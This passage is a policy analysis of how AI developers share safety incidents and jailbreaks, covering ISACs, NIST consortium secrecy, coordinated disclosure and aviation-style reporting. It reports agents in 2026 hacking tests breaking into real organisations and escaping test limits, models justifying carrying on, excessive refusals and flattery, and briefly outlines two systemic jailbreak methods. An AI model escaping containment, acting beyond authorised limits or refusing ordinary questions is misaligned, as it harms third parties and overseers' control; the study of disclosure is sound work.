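2. The centre's analysts check that the attack is real and compare it with other reports. If the bank wants to stay anonymous, they remove details that would identify it.
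3. The analysts judge how urgent the warning is, add advice on blocking the attack, and label the alert to show who may see it.
4. The centre sends the alert to its members. At some firms, security software reads the technical traces and blocks them automatically.
5. Members that see the same attack report back, and the analysts update the alert.

When analysts relay a bank's report to its competitors, the bank doesn't have to admit to them that criminals got through its defenses, and the competitors don't have to judge whether the report is reliable.

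AI developers could copy most of this, but they would find it harder to stay anonymous. FS-ISAC has thousands of member firms, while the Frontier Model Forum has six, and a jailbreak report will often reveal which model its finder was testing.

Banks also have less to be ashamed of when they report an attack. The bank is usually the victim and can blame the criminals, whereas a developer whose AI agent breaks into someone else's computers has to report its own failure. So even if banks share incidents readily, AI companies would probably be less willing to.

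### When competitors gain from sharing

The economists Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn modelled this kind of exchange in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003). They found that firms that share can reach the same level of security at a lower cost. For example, suppose two similar firms each want 12 units of protection, and half of what either one learns also protects the other. Without sharing, each has to pay for all 12 units. If they share, each can pay for 8, because the other's work adds 4.

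But a firm that keeps its findings to itself still receives the other's 4 units and avoids the cost of sharing. Gordon and his colleagues concluded that without a further incentive, each firm will try to free-ride on the other's spending and both will invest too little. Even when both firms share honestly, sharing can lower security if they cut their own spending by more than the exchange adds.

Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose were more optimistic in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005). In their model, two firms compete on price and customers care about security. A firm that shares more information also invests more in security. They also found that sharing is more valuable when the two products are close substitutes, and that larger firms gain more from it.

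This is surprising because people usually assume fierce competition makes firms secretive. It happens in the model because better security attracts customers to both products, so the firms don't have to compete as hard on price. Both papers are theoretical and don't measure what firms actually share.

The leading developers are large and their chatbots are fairly close substitutes, so Gal-Or and Ghose's result suggests that they have a lot to gain from sharing such information. The result probably applies best to flaws that customers would notice, such as one that exposes their private conversations. A jailbreak that helps someone attack a third party may not affect demand at all.

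### What auditors found in the US government's programme

The US government has run a much larger experiment in sharing. Besides its antitrust exemption, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 led to a free service called Automated Indicator Sharing. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs the service, which lets participants' computers exchange "indicators", such as an internet address that attackers use, without anyone writing a report.

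In a 2020 audit covering 2017 and 2018, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that the service had grown in both participants and indicators, with about 250 participants at the end of 2018. But the indicators often lacked the context that recipients needed to act on them, partly because few participants were sending indicators.

A 2024 audit found that the number of participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, while the number of indicators shared dropped by 93%. One important federal agency had stopped contributing because of security concerns about transferring information, and CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping participants that supplied data.

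The programme was free and automatic, and the law protected companies that took part, which removed several of the usual excuses for not sharing. Most participants still preferred receiving information to sharing it, as Gordon and his colleagues would have predicted, so the volume depended on a few large contributors. A forum with six members has the same weakness, and outsiders could easily miss it if the forum published only a total for all members.

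In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended creating an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) to share warnings about AI security across critical industries. The Department of Homeland Security would lead it, with help from NIST's AI centre and the national cyber director. Given that purpose, it was designed at least as much for companies that use AI as for those that develop it. It is unclear whether the department has opened the AI-ISAC. OpenAI and Anthropic did not mention one when they described whom they had told about the incidents of summer 2026.

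### The incidents of summer 2026

Those incidents are the best public test so far of whether AI developers warn one another. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and staff connected their agents to the breach the next day, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face and publicly acknowledged on 21 July that its models were responsible (OpenAI, 2026).

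Anthropic began reviewing its own hacking tests two days later. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it checked 141,006 test runs and by 24 July had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. All three occurred in tests built by Irregular, a company that assesses AI models' hacking abilities for several developers. On 27 July Anthropic notified Irregular and tried to notify the three organisations. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

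On 5 August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems, also during a test by Irregular. Irregular told Reuters that the cause was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Two days later, US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to ask when Meta had detected the activity, when it had told the victim, and whether it had told any federal agency.

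| Incident | When the developer or tester found it | Who heard privately | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, July | 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the breach | Hugging Face, by 21 July | 16 July (Hugging Face); 21 July (OpenAI) |
| Claude models break into three organisations, from April | 24 July | Irregular and two of the victims, 27 July | 30 July |
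| OpenAI models break into a real website in Irregular's tests | Not stated | OpenAI, from Irregular, 29 July | 4 August |
| OpenAI and Anthropic models exceed the limits of a British government test, late July | 28 July | OpenAI, from the testers, 3 August | 4 August |
| A Meta model breaks into a company in Irregular's tests | Not stated | Not stated | 5 August |
| An OpenAI model breaks into an Australian government site, June | Mid-August | The Australian government, 10 September | 24 September |
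| An early Claude model breaks into a real system, January | August | The affected parties, date not stated | After 31 August |

Companies that knew whom they had harmed generally told the victims within days. The Australian case was the main exception.

#### The delay in Australia

In June an experimental OpenAI model broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public site with totals on health spending. The company says it found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the activity in mid-August, while checking older training and tests for more victims after the Hugging Face breach. The review also found activity involving three other Australian public bodies, though some of the data the models collected there appears to have been public.

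OpenAI did not notify the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed a department's general address. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public two weeks later and said the company had taken "way too long", according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). He dated the breach to 18 July rather than June.

The careless choice of address explains little of the delay. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) reports that staff checked that inbox once a day, so using it should have added about a day. OpenAI had already known for more than three weeks, and in that time, on 26 August, it published its full technical report on the Hugging Face incident.

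The first message also left a lot unexplained. OpenAI told the government which flaw the model had found, but Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, said officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until the company gave them a technical briefing on 22 September. OpenAI has since apologised.

### What other developers heard first

No public record shows that OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta privately warned another developer about any of these incidents before announcing it.

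Anthropic says that OpenAI's public disclosure prompted its review. If OpenAI had warned it earlier, Anthropic might have started earlier. On 24 July, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that people at other AI companies were publicly asking how the break-in had happened. OpenAI replied that it would publish a technical report "for everyone" once it finished its review. The executives would have had less reason to ask in public if their engineers already had the answers, though executives don't always know what their engineers have heard.

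The Frontier Model Forum's exchange is confidential, so the lack of public reports is weak evidence that members shared nothing through it. Its agreement covers models' ability to act autonomously and carry out cyberattacks, so members could have used it to discuss agents that broke into another company. The Forum's account of its first year of sharing dates from May, before any of these incidents became known.

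A private warning about the Hugging Face breach would not have given other developers much of a head start, because OpenAI went public the day after it connected its agents to the attack. It had a better opportunity to warn them weeks earlier. In late May, one of its teams noticed that agents were leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 5 July the company opened a security incident after the agents' activity caused an outage, but the leaders who handled it did not understand what the agents had been doing. They fixed some weaknesses and let the tests resume.

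OpenAI could hardly warn Anthropic about something its own managers had not understood. It has since written clearer rules on when staff must pass on a concern and who can stop a test. For this kind of incident, such rules may help other developers more than a better channel between companies would, because companies can only share what someone inside them has recognised as important.

The response to the outage also shows that some information is easier to share than other information. According to its timeline, OpenAI notified the software company JFrog on 8 July about a flaw that the agents had exploited. Security teams routinely send such notices, and JFrog could fix the flaw. But there was no comparable routine for telling other developers that agents had started to cooperate in ways nobody intended. This finding was arguably more important to them than the flaw, because they train similar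 agents.

#### Warnings from testers

The private warnings on record came from testers. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that Irregular had told it on 29 July about a break-in by OpenAI models. Irregular's warning came two days after Anthropic had notified Irregular of its own incidents. Anthropic's discovery therefore probably helped OpenAI find a similar problem, though there is no sign that the two companies discussed it.

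Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all broke into outside organisations while Irregular was testing them. A shared tester can notice when the same problem affects several clients, much as an ISAC's analysts can. But the fault was in Irregular's own testing environment, which gave it a commercial reason to play the problem down. Developers that did not use Irregular had to wait for the public announcements.

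The other warning came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. On 25 July, four days after OpenAI's announcement, it began a hacking test in which it deliberately gave agents internet access. Three days later its monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. The institute identified 19 events in which models had gone beyond the limits of the test. Two involved an OpenAI model, and the institute told OpenAI about them on 3 August. The others involved another developer's models, and Anthropic has confirmed that its Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in the test.

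The institute must have heard about the Hugging Face incident, which was widely reported, before it started testing, but it still left internet access on. A tester cannot work out which of its own precautions are inadequate just from a warning that agents have escaped from someone else's test. OpenAI's full report, which might have helped more, came out five weeks after its first announcement.

#### Early accounts and later corrections

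Companies that disclose quickly will get some things wrong. On 30 July Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. Anthropic later withdrew much of this explanation. It concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and that it had relied too heavily on what they wrote about their own beliefs.

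In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic found test runs that its first search had missed. One contained a fourth break-in, from January. The company then searched about 481 million records from tests and training, looked more closely at 9.2 million of them, and found no further cases as serious.

A developer that relied on the July account might have checked only its test environments and not how its models reasoned. But the early notice let the victims start repairs, and it gave Meta and others a reason to look for similar problems. An ISAC sends an alert first and corrects it later, an approach that would suit AI incidents too.

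Public detail also helped competitors. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company used OpenAI's account to build simulations for testing its own models, and it thanked OpenAI for publishing the details. It also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow a list of practices, such as confirming before each test that the agents cannot reach the internet, checking that the task can be solved, and monitoring the agents in real time.

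### Testing each other's models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to test each other's models. Each gave the other access to its public models with some of the usual safeguards switched off. They published the results on 27 August 2025.

| | Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models | OpenAI's tests of Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 |
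| Better results | o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better in most tests | The Claude models were good at following a developer's rules over a user's, and rarely made up facts |
| Worse results | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with dangerous requests, such as planning an attack | The Claude models refused up to 70% of questions in some tests of factual accuracy, and resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini |

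Several models from both companies also flattered users too readily. Neither company published how many flaws it fixed because of the other's tests. OpenAI said that GPT-5, released earlier that month, had improved on flattery, made-up facts and resistance to misuse, but the company was already working on these problems.

The exercise shows that Anthropic and OpenAI were willing to let each other find and publish faults even though they were rivals. That same summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing OpenAI staff of breaking the terms of use, but said it would still allow access for safety tests.

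The exercise is weaker evidence that the companies would report what they find in their own unreleased models. Anyone with an account could already study most of the models involved, and both companies knew in advance that the results would become public, so they could prepare for the embarrassment and share it equally. A company that discovers a serious flaw outside such an exercise has to decide alone whether to tell anyone, and gains nothing immediate by doing so.

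### Project Glasswing

Anthropic set up a different kind of exchange, Project Glasswing, in April 2026. It gave selected organisations access to its model Claude Mythos Preview so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. The company did not release the model to the public because it was so good at finding flaws in software. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model.

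By the launch, Anthropic had used the model to find thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the OpenBSD operating system, was 27 years old. Software makers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws, partly because people had to check each finding before passing it on.

Anthropic's first update, in May, gave more detail on open-source software, which anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. Outside security firms and Anthropic's staff had checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model rated as serious, and about nine in ten were real. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75. Large organisations can move faster. In April, a single release of Mozilla's Firefox browser fixed 271 flaws that the model had found.

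Anthropic told the maintainers first and kept the technical details from the public until a fix was available. The partners also agreed to share what they learned with one another as far as they could. Three of the partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, belong to the Frontier Model Forum, but OpenAI and Meta were not among the launch partners.

Glasswing publishes how many flaws it found, checked, reported and fixed, so its figures are much better than those from the Forum's exchange. They also show that maintainers have fixed only one in seven of the serious flaws they know about. More sharing would not solve that problem, because another warning mostly adds to the backlog.

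But the project deals with flaws in ordinary software, most of which belongs to someone else. Anthropic gains credit for finding a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, but it would gain much less from announcing ways to make Claude misbehave.

### What members share and what they withhold

Developers seem to share most readily when the flaw is in another company's product, when an outsider is to blame, or when the facts are about to become public anyway. They also give trusted evaluators some information that, as far as is known, they don't give one another. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models and a lot of non-public information for a report it published in May 2026. METR documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users'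 intentions, some of which involved escaping from a test environment.

METR, an outsider, collected and published the cases, so other developers could learn that agents sometimes escaped two months before the Hugging Face announcement. METR could do this partly because it does not compete with the companies that gave it access.

Companies are more reluctant to reveal early signs of trouble, complete records, and how often smaller incidents happen. Anthropic said in July that it would publish one lightly edited transcript but had to withhold the others to protect the affected organisations. This is a fair reason to withhold the victims' details, but it doesn't explain why a company would withhold totals. Casar (2026), a US congressman, complained in September that Anthropic had not answered his questions about how many times in the past year a model it used internally had acted outside its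 authorised environment, and whether the company had told anyone.

MeriTalk reports that on 30 July a coalition of AI policy and safety groups asked the Trump administration for an independent investigation of the Hugging Face breach, including whether existing ways of reporting such incidents were adequate. Unlike outsiders, an investigator could compare private messages with public announcements.

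A few published figures would answer most of the question without such an investigation:

- **Incidents found:** how many times a year each developer's models act outside their authorised limits, by severity.
- **Time to notice:** how many days pass between a discovery and the first notice to the victim, to other developers, to a government and to the public.
- **Warnings sent and received:** how many each member of a forum sends. A total for the whole forum could hide the fact that one company supplies nearly all of them.
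- **Results:** how often a recipient finds the same problem in its own systems, and how often it fixes it. The US government's programme shows that a large volume of warnings can be of little use.

The second figure would be the most revealing. If members typically hear about a serious problem weeks before the public does, the private channel gives them early warning that announcements cannot. If they hear on the same day, the channel adds little for incidents, though it may still be useful for sharing jailbreaks that nobody should publish. The Frontier Model Forum could start with the date OpenAI first told other members about the Hugging Face breach.

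## What confidentiality protects and what it costs

Consortium members have four good reasons to keep information secret, but some justify more secrecy than others. For example, the Frontier Model Forum could publish the date of a warning about a jailbreak without helping an attacker, but publishing the jailbreak itself would be much riskier.

| What secrecy protects | What could happen without it | How long the need lasts |
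|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets, such as how a developer trains its safeguards | Rivals copy the method, so companies stop sharing | Until the method is outdated or widely known |
| Unpatched flaws | Attackers use a flaw before anyone fixes it | Until a fix exists and users have installed it |
| Dangerous knowledge, such as correct instructions for making a virus more contagious | Someone follows the instructions | Possibly forever |
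| Candour about mistakes | Engineers and companies stop admitting them | As long as someone could use the admission against them |

Dangerous knowledge is the only kind that might need to stay secret permanently. To keep members candid, a consortium usually has to hide who made a mistake, but it can publish what others should learn from it.

Secrecy can also hide things that outsiders have good reason to know. A member may contribute nothing. It may have weak safeguards that only the other members know about, while customers see its name on the membership list. It may steer a guideline towards its own product, or use what it hears in meetings to plan its business. Or it may keep quiet about a failure that harmed the public. Outsiders who are told only that the information is confidential cannot judge whether withholding it is justified.

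### What the NIST contract keeps secret

The NIST consortium's original 2023 contract lets a member give NIST proprietary information. NIST may not pass it to other members outside the federal government, and companies that want to exchange secrets must make separate agreements. This suits a company that wants NIST's private opinion of a test, but membership alone gives nobody a right to learn what the other members know. Ten developers would need 45 agreements to cover every pair, and 280 members would need 39,060.

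The results of joint work stay within the consortium until NIST publishes them, after a 30-day review. A review like this lets a company spot a trade secret that someone included by mistake. It might also give the company time to argue against an unflattering result.

Public records law can force NIST, as a federal agency, to disclose documents that members gave it. The law exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information, so a company's technical methods are fairly safe. But it doesn't exempt documents just because they are embarrassing, so a cautious lawyer would probably advise members not to put candid admissions in an email to the agency.

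The contract also excludes tests of specific models that raise national security concerns. Members can discuss how to measure whether models in general could help someone make a biological weapon, but they can't test a particular company's model for that ability if the results would be sensitive. This is sensible for a body of this size, but it means members may know no more than the public about how dangerous a new model is.

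#### What changed in 2026

According to NIST's guidance for members, the amended contract limits their public statements about the consortium to a set text of three sentences. The text states that the member is collaborating with NIST, that NIST does not evaluate or endorse commercial products, and where to find more information. Members may repost NIST's announcements but not other people's. They send drafts of opinion articles to NIST for clearance before publishing them. It is unclear whether this applies to every article about AI or only to those about the consortium.

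Part of this rule makes sense, because without it a company could advertise its membership as a government seal of approval, which is one of the easiest ways to free-ride. But it also appears to stop a union institute from saying publicly that it objected to a draft and lost the argument. NIST could forbid claims of endorsement and still let members describe their own positions.

NIST also gives the complete list of the consortium's activities, goals and outcomes only to members, according to its invitation to new applicants. Some entries may be sensitive, but disclosing a task group's goal would rarely reveal a trade secret or how to make a weapon. Withholding the list is the hardest part of the consortium's secrecy to defend, especially because NIST originally promised that the work would be open and transparent.

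Outsiders can't check how much of the 2023 contract survives, because NIST sends the amendment to members and the new template only to qualifying applicants. There are some clues:

| Subject | 2023 contract | Likely position now |
|---|---|---|
| Proprietary information | NIST may receive it but not pass it to other non-federal members | Unclear |
| Results | Secret until NIST publishes, after a 30-day review | Probably unchanged |
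| Public records law | Can force disclosure | Still applies, whatever the contract provides |
| National security | Leaves out sensitive tests of specific models | Separate groups may do some of this work |
| Public statements | Approved wording | One set text, with clearance for opinion articles |

The NIST document that members received is only an amendment, so any clause it doesn't mention presumably still applies. NIST's 2026 contract for a food-testing consortium also keeps results secret until publication and gives members at least 30 days to review them, which suggests NIST still considers these terms normal. But the food contract rules out any exchange of proprietary information, so the channel for trade secrets isn't standard.

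The national security exclusion may have changed the most. The May 2026 notice allows separate research groups for national security work, and NIST has sole discretion over who participates, according to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026). NIST planned to settle the requirements for classified work after the launch. Ordinary members may therefore be unable to see the consortium's most important work.

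### One jailbreak under three sets of rules

Suppose that on 1 March an engineer at company A finds a way of wording requests that gets A's model to write working malware. She tries it on models from companies B, C and D, and it works on all of them. A and B belong to both the NIST consortium and the Frontier Model Forum, C belongs only to the consortium, and D belongs to neither.

A could give the prompts to NIST that day as proprietary information. NIST would then know about the flaw but could not warn B or C, which would have to wait for A to sign an agreement with them. If the engineer found the jailbreak during the consortium's joint work, it would probably count as a result that members could discuss among themselves. A working attack might then circulate among hundreds of organisations, most of which have no model to fix. Meanwhile, D would have to wait for NIST to publish, and the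 30-day review would delay publication without setting a date for it.

A could warn B and the other members through the Frontier Model Forum the same day, and they would be allowed to use the prompts only for safety and security. This is probably the quickest way to reach B. But A can also choose to tell nobody, and even if it does share the prompts, C and D would hear nothing because the Forum restricts its exchange to member firms. As far as is publicly known, the Forum's agreement never requires members to tell the public.

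The third option is coordinated disclosure, which software security teams have used for decades. The person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the companies that can fix it, and everyone keeps quiet for a fixed period. The finder or a coordinator then publishes the flaw, usually even if some companies have not finished fixing it. The best-known coordinator is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has taken reports since 1988 and normally allows 45 days before publication.

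| Who hears | NIST consortium | Frontier Model Forum | Coordinated disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | After an agreement with A, or during joint work | 1 March, if A chooses | Within days |
| C | After an agreement with A, or during joint work | Never, unless A uses another channel | Within days |
| D | When NIST publishes, or through another channel | Never, unless A uses another channel | Within days |
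| The public | 31 March at the earliest, with no fixed date | Possibly never | About 15 April |

Coordinated disclosure reaches the most companies that can fix the flaw, but the public notice also gives attackers a hint, a risk that the Forum's exchange avoids. The coordinator can reduce this risk by describing the type of attack without publishing prompts that work.

#### Labelling who may see what

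Participants can use the *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* to control how far a warning spreads during those 45 days. FIRST, an international association of security teams, defines four TLP labels that tell recipients how widely they may share information. CISA explains that an optional, stricter version of the amber label keeps information inside the recipient's own organisation.

| Label | Who may see the information | Possible use for A's jailbreak |
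|---|---|---|
| Red | Only the named recipients | Samples of the malware that the models wrote |
| Amber, strict version | The recipient's organisation | Working prompts, for the affected developers' safety teams |
| Amber | The recipient's organisation and clients who need to know | Advice for businesses that run the affected models |
| Green | Peers and partner organisations, but not public channels | A general description, so that other developers can test their models |
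| Clear | Anyone | The public notice on 15 April |

The source of the information picks its Traffic Light Protocol label, and recipients need the source's explicit permission to share the information more widely, according to EGI, a European federation for research computing. The labels work only if recipients respect them. Banks have a reason to, because FS-ISAC's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Designations* makes the labels part of the centre's operating rules. An AI consortium could do the same and suspend a member that leaked.

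#### A real case from 2025

The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon has already handled a case like this one. *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two methods that worked with almost the same wording on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and others. In one, the user asked the model to imagine a scenario inside another, and in the other, the user asked it how it should not reply.

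The centre notified most of the developers on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X, which then ran Grok, on 8 April. It published on 25 April, so most developers had 50 days to prepare but X had only 17. The centre reported that various companies had changed their services to block the jailbreaks. But only DeepSeek's entry includes a statement from the company, which called the problem a traditional jailbreak and not "an architectural-level vulnerability". Outsiders can't tell which of the other companies fixed what, so even a process that ends in publication may reveal little about how companies responded.

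#### When the finder is an outsider

The engineer in the example works for a member of both bodies. A university student who found the same jailbreak could not use the Forum's exchange and might struggle to report it at all. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% offered no channel for reporting flaws and many of the others excluded jailbreaks.

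The student would also have to contact every affected company herself. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that recipients do not pass reports on by default. Only three let the reporter stay anonymous. The researchers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including the main developers and the Forum, and built a tool that can send one report to several developers and coordinators. This can reduce the paperwork, but companies can still ignore the report.

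OpenAI and Anthropic pay outsiders for jailbreaks related to biological and other weapons, but restrict what they may disclose. Gleave and his co-author, Rich Barton-Cooper, report that Anthropic's programme forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks without the company's consent, "even resolved ones", and that OpenAI's confidentiality agreement covers all findings. It is unclear whether someone who has signed can warn a second developer whose model has the same flaw. Keeping the prompts secret protects the public, but a company that also conceals whether it fixed the flaw is mainly protecting its reputation.

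Anthropic has a more open programme for jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with hacking. Researchers don't have to sign a confidentiality agreement, can tell other affected developers, and can publish once they agree on the timing with Anthropic. Other developers offer researchers less. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI's safety address a jailbreak and evidence that xAI's model would explain how to build a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suggest that companies may avoid acknowledging such reports because a written record could help someone who later sues them.

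Developers can be stricter about other people's flaws than about their own. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets deadlines for disclosing flaws that its models find in other organisations' software. The current limit is 90 days. For reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to publish details after 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others, or when a fix comes out, if sooner. If nobody replies to a report within 15 days, it will try to bring in an outside coordinator. The policy generally doesn't cover reports that outsiders send Anthropic about its own products. A consortium could ask its members to accept similar deadlines for jailbreaks of their own models.

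### Rambus and the vague disclosure rule

Members can also use secrecy to gain a private advantage from shared work. The best-known accusation of this kind is against Rambus, an American company that designs memory technology and licenses it to chipmakers. In the early 1990s it joined JEDEC, a standards body whose specifications let memory chips from different manufacturers work in the same computer.

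Rambus had applied for a broad patent in 1990. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Rambus listened as JEDEC's members discussed features for their next standards, amended its patent applications to cover some of those features, and did not tell the committee. It left JEDEC in 1996. Once chipmakers had committed to the standards, Rambus demanded royalties and sued companies that refused to pay.

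The FTC brought a case against Rambus in 2002. An administrative judge dismissed it, but in 2006 the commissioners unanimously overruled him. They found that Rambus had deceived JEDEC and had unlawfully gained monopoly power over four technologies in the standards. They later capped the royalties it could charge.

A federal appeals court overturned the decision in 2008. The FTC had concluded that if Rambus had disclosed its patents, JEDEC would either have picked other technologies or made Rambus promise reasonable royalties. The court held that a royalty promise would have changed only the price, and that a company does not break monopoly law just by using deception to charge more. Since the FTC had not shown that JEDEC would have picked other technologies, its case failed. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal.

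The judges also doubted that Rambus had broken JEDEC's disclosure rules, because the rules were unclear. An earlier court had complained of "a staggering lack of defining details" in them. Members disagreed about whether they had to reveal patent applications or only patents, and how closely a patent had to relate to a standard.

Standards bodies learned from this and similar disputes. JEDEC's later rules specify when members must disclose patents that a standard may need, and commit members to license them on reasonable terms unless they give notice that they will not. VITA, which sets standards for specialised computer hardware, went further in 2007 by requiring working group members to declare, before the group chose a technology, the highest royalty they would charge. The Justice Department had already reviewed the policy and said it did not intend to challenge it.

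NIST's consortium is only partly protected against a similar problem. Its members dedicate inventions from the joint work to the public domain, but this doesn't cover patents they already hold or obtain through separate research. A company could promote a testing method in a task group without mentioning that it has applied for a patent on it. If a standards body later adopts the method from a zero draft, the patent may come to light under that body's patent rules, but by then the experts will have built the draft around the method.

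In AI, unpublished results may be a bigger risk than patents. A developer could recommend a safety test because it knows from such results that its own model does well on the test and a rival's does badly. Consortium rules could require members to declare these results, along with patents, patent applications and investments, before they propose a text. The Rambus case suggests that the rules should state exactly what members have to declare and by when, because a court may not punish a company for breaking a vague rule.

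### How aviation publishes lessons without names

Aviation has a better record of letting people report mistakes candidly while still sharing the lessons. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood the clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. About six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

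The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a reporting programme, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the job and has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. The system works in four steps:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or other worker sends NASA a report, with contact details on a separate strip.
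2. Analysts read the report and may call the reporter to clear up details. If they find an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA or others who can deal with it.
3. NASA returns the strip to the reporter as proof of the report, and removes names and other identifying details from its records.
4. NASA adds many of the reports to a public database and prints instructive ones in a monthly newsletter.

The FAA also will usually not penalize a pilot who breaks a rule by accident and reports it to NASA within ten days, though it can still record the violation. NASA has received more than two million reports. They can show that a problem exists and how it happens, but not how common it is, because reporting is voluntary.

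The system's confidentiality covers near misses but not accidents. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and names the airline in its public reports, so an airline cannot keep a crash secret by first describing it to NASA.

#### What a version for AI would need

Removing names from a report would protect an AI company much less than it protects a pilot, because there are few leading developers. If each published detail fits half of the developers, one detail cuts six candidates to three, and a second leaves one or two. In July 2026, a report that an agent had escaped from a hacking test and attacked a platform that hosts AI models would have identified OpenAI almost immediately.

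In its food-testing consortium, NIST plans to publish members' results under codes instead of names. That probably hides their identities when many laboratories measure the same sample. In AI, an unusual result could identify the company behind it even under a code.

A reporting system for AI would therefore do better to protect people than companies. Large developers have thousands of employees, so an engineer who reports a problem has a better chance of staying anonymous than her employer does. She would still need legal protection against retaliation, because colleagues who worked on the same test might guess who wrote the report.

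Collecting reports from more kinds of organisation would also help. Hospitals, banks, testing firms and universities all use advanced models and see them fail. If a report that an agent deleted records and lied about it could have come from any of hundreds of organisations, it reveals little about where the incident happened. The operator could also wait until it had several similar cases and publish the pattern without describing any one of them in detail. That would protect the reporters better but delay publication, so urgent hazards would need a faster private alert.

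The operator should be neither a regulator nor a competitor, and should not get most of its money from the developers. NIST formally meets these conditions, but it was recently tasked with promoting American AI, which could make people who file reports doubt that it would publish bad news. The centre at Carnegie Mellon has the right experience with security flaws, but would need more expertise in how models behave. Either would also need a law limiting how officials can use the reports, since a promise from NASA alone would not have protected pilots from the FAA.

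Such a system would suit near misses, which developers now have little reason to reveal. It should not replace public reports on serious incidents. If an agent breaks into a hospital's network, the hospital and its patients need to know whose agent it was, even if that embarrasses the developer.

### Combining secrecy with accountability

#### Graded access

Graded access gives each group only the information it needs, as the Traffic Light Protocol does. It is probably the best way to handle dangerous knowledge, because the most harmful material never has to become public. But it does little for accountability by itself, since the people with full access are often the ones whose conduct is in question.

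A consortium could solve this by giving two or three independent researchers its complete records under a confidentiality agreement. Each year they would publish an opinion on whether members share promptly and whether the public guidelines reflect what members know privately. They should be able to criticise a member without its permission and without members dismissing them for it. The nuclear industry kept its plant ratings from the public too, but a regulator also oversaw the plants.

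Each additional reader makes a leak slightly more likely. Three careful researchers add much less risk than the many engineers at six companies who already have access, so the extra risk seems worth taking.

#### Delayed publication

Delayed publication works well when someone can fix a flaw completely. Anthropic generally plans to wait 30 days after a fix before publishing full technical details, which gives users time to install the fix. A fixed deadline also puts pressure on a slow company, since the flaw will become public whether or not the company has acted.

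Jailbreaks fit this approach less well. A developer can often block a particular wording on its own service within days, but a variation may work on its next model. If the affected model is open-weight, people will keep running old copies that nobody can repair. For the most dangerous jailbreaks, a consortium could publish after 45 days that each flaw existed, how serious it was and how long each company took to respond, but keep the prompts secret indefinitely.

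A 30-day deadline could also make many flaws public before overworked volunteers have repaired them. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of fixes for 629, about one in eight. Anthropic tries to avoid this problem by sending reports only as fast as maintainers can handle them. But the deadline starts only when the maintainer receives the report, so flaws waiting to be reported have no deadline. Outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws as real, but Anthropic had passed on only 1,862 flaws checked this way, partly because it lacked the capacity to send more.

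#### Published counts

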